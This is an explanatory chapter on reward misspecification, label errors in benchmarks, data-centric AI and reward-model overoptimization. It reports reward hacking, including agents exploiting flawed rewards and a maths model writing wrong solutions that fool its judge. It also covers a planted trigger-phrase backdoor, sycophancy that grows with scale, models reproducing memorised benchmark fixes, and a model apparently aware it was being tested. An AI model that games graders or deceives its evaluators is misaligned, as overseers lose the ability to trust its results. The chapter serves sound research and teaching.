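A model trained on a fixed set of labelled examples is exposed to the labellers' errors only in those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own outputs, so it can move towards outputs where the reward is wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a response to COVID, an Atari game and insulin treatment. They kept each reward fixed and changed the size of the agent's network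 by factors of 100 to 10,000.

In five of the nine cases, larger networks did better on the flawed reward but worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the fall in true reward was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. For example, if twenty cars travel at 30 metres per second when the car stays on the slip road, and all twenty-one travel at 25 when it merges, stopping the car gives a higher average speed (600/21 = 28.6 metres per second), but its passengers never finish their commute.

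This resembles the polynomial example in which a straight line came closer to the goal than a quadratic. Either the smaller network could not represent the exploit or training did not find it, so the designers' mistake did less harm. A strong correlation between the flawed and true rewards gave little protection. In most cases the two correlated positively, even for fully trained agents, and the true reward still fell.

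In the other four cases, larger networks did no harm despite the flawed rewards. Three of these rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. The fourth rewarded an agent flying a plane in an Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points under the game's own rules. But one of the harmless cases turned harmful when the researchers trained an agent of the same size for longer, so increasing network size is not the only way to expose a reward's flaws.

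Language models go through both stages in a single training run. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging each solution. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model reached 72.6%, surpassing its judge as Burns's students surpassed their supervisors. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. A model trained against the correct answers reached 77.3%.

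The likely reason is that training first removes the wrong solutions that the judge catches. After that, the model can gain more reward only on problems it cannot solve, by writing wrong solutions that look right. If the judge accepts these more reliably than correct solutions, the model begins to write them for problems it can solve too. Kenton and colleagues found that a still weaker judge was fooled sooner. Adding a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that level for much longer. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every argument by writing at length.

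### Popular falsehoods

A model can learn errors from pretraining even without a judge to fool, because its training target includes falsehoods that people repeat. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful.

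The scoring and the choice of questions caused part of this trend. Evasive answers counted as truthful, which favours small models that give uninformative answers. The researchers had also selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But another family of models, which played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. And when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The larger models had evidently learned misconceptions as well as facts.

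The trend has since reversed in at least one model family. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested the base versions of Qwen2.5, before any corrective training, on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. The model with 0.5 billion parameters chose the false answer 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the model with 72 billion chose it 12% of the time. In 2021, no model had done significantly better than guessing on a multiple-choice version.

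The questions have been public since 2021, so the newer models may have been trained on them or on discussions of them. Canale did not check for this. Another possible explanation is that a better predictor is better at identifying a quiz as a place for accepted answers, just as a model can learn to tell a medical reference site from a forum. Neither would make the model truthful in a context where the falsehood is the likely response. As the same Qwen2.5 models became more accurate on these questions with size, the share of their answers that agreed with a view the user had just stated also rose, from 61% to 96%, mostly on political questions.

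### How much effort does a correction take?

Canale also measured how much further training it takes to bring a model's errors below a fixed level. For false answers, the level was 10%, and the model could not lose more than 2 points on a test of general knowledge. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the number of training examples needed scaled as model size to the power −1.05, so a model twice as large needed about half as many. Each example takes twice as much computation in a model twice as large, so the total computation hardly changed.

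Larger models started closer to the 10% level, however, which accounts for much of the advantage. When Canale measured the computation needed to halve each model's own initial error, it grew with an exponent of 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00). An exponent of 1 means that the correction takes a constant share of a budget that grows with the model. The advantage also came mostly from the smaller models. A repetition on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters gave a more favourable result for truthfulness, which also held when the target was to halve each model's initial error.

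Canale ran this pilot alone on two families of open models, using two-choice questions and light fine-tuning, and makes no claim about frontier systems. The extra examples had correct answers, so the experiment changed the training target and measured how quickly models moved to the new one, which is a narrower question than whether scale removes errors.

In another part of the pilot, Canale planted a hidden behaviour, triggered by a secret phrase, in five models. When the corrective examples included the phrase, 128 to 256 of them removed the behaviour at every model size. When the examples left it out, as they would if nobody knew where the error was, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

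### When scale narrows the gap

A larger model cannot change the gap between the training target and the goal. It can still end up closer to the goal than the target is if training stops before the model matches the target and leaves it on the side nearer the goal, as happened with the successful students.

A model can avoid copying the errors in its labels only if it has learned the goal from some other source, the errors are hard to predict from the inputs, and training stops before the model learns them anyway. A developer needs some correct labels to judge when to stop training, though perhaps far fewer than it would take to teach the task from scratch. Greater capability helps because a more capable model can learn more from a small amount of good evidence.

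When the errors follow a simple rule and there are plenty of labels, the gap between the model's output and the goal remains at any scale. This would have been true of the hospital software that predicted costs. Medical knowledge from other sources would not have helped, because the loss penalised every departure from cost.

Larger models end up further from the goal when smaller models fell short of the training target in a way that happened to help, or when the model can seek out cases where the reward is wrong. The sudden drops that Pan reported make this hard to predict from tests on smaller models.

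## Why did attention move from architectures to datasets?

If larger models reproduce the systematic errors in their labels, it makes sense to examine the labels. For decades, most researchers focused on the model instead. They measured progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and most benchmarks came with a fixed training set too. The online textbook chapter *The Data-Centric AI Paradigm* explains that this convention made results comparable across papers and let researchers credit improvements to the algorithm. The convention also led a generation of practitioners to take the data as given, although the data are what they control most in a working system.

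In March 2021 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the teaching platform DeepLearning.AI, began a campaign to shift developers' attention from models to data. The Forbes article *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI* (2021) describes the two approaches he contrasted. In the model-centric approach, developers collect all the data they can, then keep improving the model until it can handle the noise in the data. In the data-centric approach, they hold the code fixed and keep improving the data. Ng argued that for many applications the code was basically a solved problem.

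### Two days at a steel plant

Ng's favourite evidence came from a steel plant that wanted software to recognise 39 kinds of defect in photographs of steel sheets. A well-tuned model reached 76.2% accuracy against a goal of 90%, according to HackerNoon's *Perks of having data centric AI in the corporate world*. Towards AI's *Data-Centric AI* reports that work on the model, including a search for better architectures, added nothing, while work on the data added 16.9 points and raised accuracy to 93.1%.

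Two labellers had marked the photographs differently. Ng says that once a team member spotted this and suggested a single convention, the plant took two days to solve a problem that had lasted for months.

No architecture could have helped, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose two labellers each mark a random half of the photographs and would disagree about 20% of the full set. The model's input is the photograph, not who labelled it, so on the disputed photographs it matches the recorded label half the time at best. Its accuracy cannot exceed 80% + 10% = 90%, however large it is. The same limit applies to accuracy measured on test photographs labelled this way. If the plant relabelled its test photographs as well, some of the 16.9 points came from a fairer test rather than a better model.

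One factory is weak evidence for a general rule, and the rule's advocate chose the example. Ng reports similar gains on solar panels and in another inspection project, but those are also industrial tasks with narrow goals.

In a study published the same year, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, East and West Africa and the United States, often for high-stakes uses such as health care. The study's title, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, comes from a remark about the profession's priorities. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early fault in the data causes trouble much later, often after the system is in use. Interviews can't show how much these faults reduced accuracy, but they suggest that the faults lasted because building models brought more prestige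 than checking records.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Label errors do more harm when the test set also contains them, because developers then use wrong answers to choose between models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for such errors in ten of the most widely used test sets.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used models to choose which labels to check. Each model made predictions only on examples it had not trained on. They used these predictions to estimate how often examples of each class were labeled as each other class. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player". This gave an estimate of the total number of errors in the test set. They then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the predicted probability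 of another label most exceeded that of the recorded label.

Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a random sample. They chose between the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong.

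| Test set | Content | Label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
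| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

Many of these errors have no single right answer. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the model's alternative label in 1,428 cases, both labels in 597, and neither in 293. In the other 598, no majority formed.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 as a whole, but it did change the ranking on the mislabelled examples. On those, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The human checks had confirmed that the errors were mostly systematic, so a larger model could learn them from the training set and repeat them on the test set.

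Suppose a large model is right on 80% of the correctly labelled images and 50% of the mislabelled ones, judged by the corrected labels, while a small model scores 77% and 75%. If 3% of the test images have wrong labels, the large model is ahead by about 2 points. At 10.7% the two are equal, and above that the small model is better. A developer who scores both on the original labels would not see this change. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found that the 18-layer ResNet-18 overtakes the 50-layer ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled test images rises by just 6%. Many companies' datasets are noisier than benchmarks such as ImageNet, so the crossover may matter more in practice than in published rankings.

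The true error rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the models did not flag, and a model will not flag the mistakes it has learned best. Used on the hospital's cost data, this kind of search would find patients whose bills were surprising given their records, but it would not reveal that bills are a poor measure of illness.

### Competitions between datasets

Anecdotes about data work are limited as evidence because the team often changes several things at once. In 2023 Samir Gadre and colleagues set up DataComp, a competition that reverses the usual benchmark by fixing the training code and letting entrants change the data. Each entrant receives the same pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web and decides which pairs to keep or which outside data to add. The organisers' code then trains a model on the result and scores it on 38 test sets.

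With the recipe fixed, a difference in score can come only from the data and random variation between runs. The choice of data had a large effect. The organisers' best selection, about 1.4 billion pairs, produced a model that classified 79.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. That was 3.7 percentage points better than OpenAI's model of the same architecture, for the same amount of computation. Smaller, strictly filtered datasets often beat larger ones from the same pool.

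DataComp-LM, a successor for language models, followed in 2024 with a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. Its best baseline filter used a simple classifier trained to tell instruction-style answers and popular explanations from ordinary web pages, and kept roughly the top-scoring tenth of the pages.

A filter like this removes junk, which reduces the estimation and optimization errors for a fixed training budget. It also changes the training target, as any change in the mixture of a corpus does. The competition's results cannot separate these two effects, and only its own tests measure whether the new target is closer to what anyone wants. If the tests share a fault with the data, the winning dataset will be one that reproduces that fault.

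### Three faults with one name

"Data quality" covers several problems. The steel plant may have too few photographs, or its labels may contain random mistakes. Both problems cause estimation error, which more photographs of the same kind reduce.

The training photographs may also leave out a kind of metal sheet, such as one made of a new alloy that reflects light differently. The training target is then undefined for that alloy, so the training loss doesn't constrain what the model does with it. Adding a few hundred photographs of the new alloy might help, even though a million more of the old alloys would not.

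Lastly, the labels may measure the wrong thing, which is the target gap. Making labels consistent does not address this. In *The Data Centric AI Approach*, Ng's ideal is that some deterministic function maps inputs to labels and the labels agree with it, but that function could still be the wrong one.

Suppose the plant tells its labellers that any scratch longer than 2 millimetres is a defect, and they apply the rule without error. Of 1,000 sheets, 60 have such a scratch. The carmaker that buys the sheets paints them and doesn't mind scratches, but it sends back 50 sheets with shallow dents, 10 of which also have a long scratch. A model that learned the labels perfectly would flag 60 sheets, including 10 of the 50 that come back. It would be wrong about 90 sheets (50 needless rejections and 40 missed dents), while a model that flagged nothing would be wrong about only 50.

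The dataset passes every internal check. The labellers never disagree, the test accuracy is 100%, and a search for suspicious labels would find none. Someone has to look at the returned sheets to find the problem, much as economists had to look at payslips.

### Graders that fail correct code

Much of the data that now shapes frontier models comes from reinforcement learning *environments* that developers build, rather than from labelled examples. Each environment contains a task and a grader, which takes the place of the label and is often a program that checks the result and returns a reward. According to *RL environments and RL for science*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so the gains between them came from this later training.

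Automatic graders apply the same rule every time, which makes the target gap easy to see. SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI coding, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and accepts a model's fix if it passes the tests that the original programmers wrote. OpenAI had already cleaned the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 of them. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the benchmark.

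OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task did not, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

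One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams would show variable types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A correct solution that uses a different name always fails. The labels contain no noise, but they measure both whether the code solves the problem and whether it uses a name that the original author happened to choose.

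The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model would struggle to score much above 84% unless it had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included details from release notes about when the project had introduced it. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks.

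OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used AI agents that could run the code, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 34.1%. Some tests were again too strict, but others were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. Lax tests were the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. So capable models help to find faulty graders, though here they missed more of the lax ones than people did.

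In a benchmark, a strict grader understates what a model can do and a lax one overstates it. When the grader's score is used as a reward, a strict grader wastes effort and teaches the model to guess at hidden requirements. A lax grader is more dangerous because it rewards work that only looks finished, as the weak judge of mathematics solutions did.

Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. Under intense training, a flaw in the reward of even one of them can amplify misaligned behaviour and score-chasing, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post on pacing AI development. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has evidence that defective environments contributed to some recent incidents.

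### Did algorithms matter more after all?

In the same post, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This fits poorly with the data-centric account and with Ng's earlier view that the code was nearly finished. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that set new records, and Kaplan credits this to better algorithms.

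Kaplan's comparison, though, is with computing power, not data. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation is needed to reach a given score, so gains from better data count as algorithmic progress too.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to break the total down by source. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and Chinchilla's correction to the balance of model size and data. Its test case is nanochat, a small language model that costs 73 dollars to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about 43,000 dollars, roughly 600 times as much. The post divides the 600 into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms,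 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on a curated corpus of educational text.

If that is right, data were the largest single source of the gain. But the author says they have no experience training language models and did not check the split in detail, so the factor of 8 is a guess.

There is also good evidence that architecture still matters. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while a Llama model with 405 billion took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits a new form of attention, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, and lower-precision arithmetic, none of which is a change to the data.

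Some progress is hard to credit to either architectures or datasets. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The gains came from reinforcement learning, where developers improve the method and the tasks together.

So Kaplan's claim counts against the idea that work on models is over, but not against the idea that the remaining error has moved into the data, because better algorithms mostly reduce the same errors that scale reduces. Suppose a coding system fails on 10% of tasks because its training falls short and on 5% because its grader rewarded the wrong thing. Halving the first kind of failure makes the system much better, but it also raises the grader's share of the failures from a third to a half.

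One result in Kaplan's post complicates this account. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the later stages of training in the same period, then ran an automated audit of their behaviour. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower scores mean less misalignment. Kaplan thinks a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training. If so, improving the model can make up for some of what the training data leave unspecified. This evidence is preliminary and comes from only four models, and the largest showed the most signs of knowing it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

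Kaplan's practical worry follows from the same result. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would have a reason to train smaller base models much harder in environments, where a faulty grader does the most harm.

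## Do larger reward models stop overoptimization?

A reward model learns its scores from people's choices, so a developer can't fix it by rewriting a rule, as they could with a faulty test. A natural remedy is to train a larger one. In experiments since 2022, larger reward models have imitated their labellers more closely, and language models could optimize against them further before quality fell. But most of these experiments define the labeller as correct, so they can't show whether a larger reward model helps when the labeller is wrong.

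### Training a reward model and selecting with it

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score. They train it on labellers' choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry model and cross-entropy loss. The loss is ln 2, or 0.693, if the reward model scores all responses equally, and 0.049 if it scores every preferred response 3 points above the other.

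The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

Both methods move the responses away from what the original language model would write. Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the gap between a language model's loss and the entropy of its data. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the probability that the reward model would score a new response from the language model below the selected one. Then u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

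At first, responses usually improve as their reward-model scores rise. Overoptimization is the stage when the score keeps rising but true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

True quality is expensive to measure because each point on a curve requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which one the gold model scored higher. They then trained new "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the other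 10,000 for testing. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

A score of 0 is the starting model's average, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the gain declines. For best-of-n, the score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is back to 0, so the selected responses are no better than unselected ones. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning score formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000.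 They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the new results matched the curve.

β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. Under reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly slowed the loss of quality. As an invented example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a score of 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. If a larger proxy halves β and leaves α at 1, the peak doubles to 2.5, but reaching it takes about 200 billion samples, so no developer would select hard enough to see the decline that follows.

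More comparisons also helped. A proxy with 12 million parameters reached higher gold scores and declined less when trained on more of them. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. In one test, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

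Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the language model being optimized. The version with 6 billion parameters started from a better score and gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that the language model's size makes no difference. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger agents often exploited flawed rewards more.

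### The gold model as the goal

In this experiment the gold model supplies the labels and is also the goal, so the target gap is zero by construction. The experiment therefore measures only how the proxy fails to imitate the gold model, through the class gap, the estimation error or the optimization error. Larger reward models come close to stopping the overoptimization caused by the class gap, since the decline weakens steadily as the proxy grows.

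Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup omits a second source of overoptimization, a mismatch between the labels and what people intend. For example, labellers may choose responses that only appear to do what they want.

An example from the paper's appendix shows the difference. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it selected a sentence about tornadoes with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, so here the proxy failed to imitate the gold model. From 30,000 samples, it selected a definition of a pothole as a weak spot that lets water in, which has a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scores the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the riddle's accepted answer. A larger proxy would not correct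 this error, because it would only learn to match the gold model more closely.

### Selecting the best of 1,000

A small calculation can include the labeller's mistakes. Suppose each response has a true score, which measures the goal and has variance 1. The labeller's judgement adds a systematic error, or bias, with variance 0.5, which might come from haste, a misconception or hidden context. The reward model is too small to imitate the labeller exactly, so it adds a capacity error with variance c. The reward-model score is the sum of these three terms. They are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so the score has variance 1.5 + c.

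The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest reward-model score averages 3.24 × √(1.5 + c). The true score accounts for 1/(1.5 + c) of the variance and, on average, the same share of any high reward-model score. The expected true score of the selected response is therefore 3.24/√(1.5 + c).

| Variance of capacity error | True score of the selected response | Labeller's score for it | Labeller's overestimate |
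|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 3.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 3.44 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 2.45 | 3.68 | 1.23 |
| 0.125 | 2.54 | 3.81 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 2.65 | 3.97 | 1.32 |

A reward model that imitates the labeller perfectly reaches 2.65, compared with 3.24 if the labels were unbiased, and no increase in capacity closes this gap. The labeller's overestimate grows with capacity, because a reward model that imitates the labeller better is also better at finding responses that appeal to the labeller's bias. A developer who asked the labeller to check the results would see an improvement of 0.89, when the true improvement was 0.60.

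At first, enlarging the reward model can still help more than removing the labeller's bias. If c is 1, removing the capacity error raises the true score from 2.05 to 2.65, while removing the bias raises it only to 2.29. Each further halving of the capacity error raises the score by less, and eventually only the bias is left to remove.

### What makes the true score fall

In this calculation, the expected true score rises in proportion to the reward-model score, so selecting harder always helps, though the true score rises by less than the reward-model score. Taking the best of about 16,000 samples with the biased labeller would do as well as taking the best of 1,000 with an unbiased one. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for a normally distributed true score with added noise that is either normal or confined to a small range. They conclude that noise of this kind cannot explain the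 falling curves they observed.

The true score falls only if the responses with the very highest reward-model scores are worse than those with merely high scores. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses exactly right, and their true scores follow a standard normal distribution. One response in 1,000 contains a strange phrase, and the reward model gives it a score of 10 although its true score is −2.

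| Samples | Chance that at least one contains the phrase | Expected true score of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

A flaw that affects 0.1% of responses hardly changes the reward model's accuracy on a test set, but it determines almost every selection from 10,000 samples. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-n suffers from the winner's curse. The highest-scoring response is often the one the reward model most overestimated, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

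Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns in the true score as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. These are the only patterns if average true quality changes direction at most once along the reward model's ranking. If quality changes direction more often, the true score could also change direction more than once. They also propose a method for finding the best amount of selection.

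Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training responses, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any labeller saw. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments. The comparisons don't define the training target for such answers, just as photographs of one metal don't define it for a new alloy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the same explanation and lists limited model capacity as one of several causes, along with yes-or-no checking of outcomes and limited context.

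Reward models can fail on unfamiliar outputs when judging one quality but not another. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for AI-generated video. The model that judged whether bodies and physics looked plausible was right 78% of the time on videos like those it had trained on and 80% on videos from other generators. The model that judged whether a video matched its prompt fell from 79% to 60%, so testing only on familiar videos would not have revealed the difference between them.

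One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, covering the distance d in k equal stages with a new proxy for each raises the final gold score by βd ln k, provided that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The new labels come from the same labellers, so the labellers' systematic errors remain. The labels also come after the strange output has appeared, which is too late if the output is an action that does lasting damage.

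Another remedy uses several reward models at once. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. It trained five proxies on the same data from different random starting points and, in one version, used the lowest of the five scores. If four proxies give a response 0.5 and the fifth gives it 3, the average is 1.0, so the response beats one that all five score at 0.9. Under the lowest-score rule, it loses, 0.5 to 0.9. This rule removed the decline in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. These gains added to those from larger proxies.

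Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. The lowest-score rule still worked. But these errors were random, and the five proxies disagree only where their shared data allow it. If every label has the same bias, all five proxies learn it, and the lowest of their scores reflects it too.

### How far the comparisons can take a reward model

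A larger reward model cannot fully replace labels either. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit that holds for any reward model. It treats the reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and, because the rewards are independent, gives no information about the others. Any method can at best pick the best suitable response among those in the dataset. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the average gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). A separate argument shows that a model with a KL divergence of K from its starting point gains at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the gain grows roughly like the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

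This growth is extremely slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add 22%. The result also suggests that the amount of optimization, measured by the divergence K, should grow in step with ln(pM), since a smaller K misses possible gains and a larger one adds only the risk of overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each dataset size M, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added noise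 that changed about a third of the labels.

The theory probably overstates how much depends on the comparisons. It treats each response's reward as unrelated to the others, but a real reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a good deal about writing and code, and it can give similar responses similar scores. A larger pretrained model would start with more of this knowledge. Still, the theory and the experiments both support the conclusion of Gao and colleagues that a reward model short of data needs new comparisons. The experiments again treat the gold model as the goal, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing the formula with human preferences for later work.

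### More accurate judges that train worse writers

Many developers now use a *generative* reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied such judges in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to choose the story with more votes. On 1,000 other pairs, it matched the votes 79% of the time. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices and used them to train language models to write stories.

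Writers trained with larger judges generally scored better with the gold judge. The researchers rated the writers with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. When the judges gave only a verdict, a writer with 4 billion parameters reached a rating of 1467 with a judge of the same size, 1513 with a judge of 8 billion and 1630 with a judge of 14 billion. Across the settings tested, each doubling of such a judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, or odds of roughly 2.2 to 1, so making the judge larger than the writer still helped. The pattern was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning first, and the judge with 8 billion parameters led to a slightly better writer than the one with 14 billion.

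Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss would withstand optimization equally well. The judges do not fit that pattern. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict compared human-written stories more accurately at every size, yet the verdict-only judges trained the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds also learned by different methods, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference. But even a single judge trained a better writer after 250 training steps, when it matched the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs, than after 300, when it matched on 82.3%.

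A likely explanation, which Raychev and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that accuracy was measured on stories by people on Reddit, while during training the judge compares stories by a language model whose style keeps changing. Under the reasoning judges, larger writer models also peaked sooner. The one with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and the one with 4 billion at about step 320. This looks more like the results of Pan and colleagues' simulations than those of Gao and colleagues' comparison of two language models.

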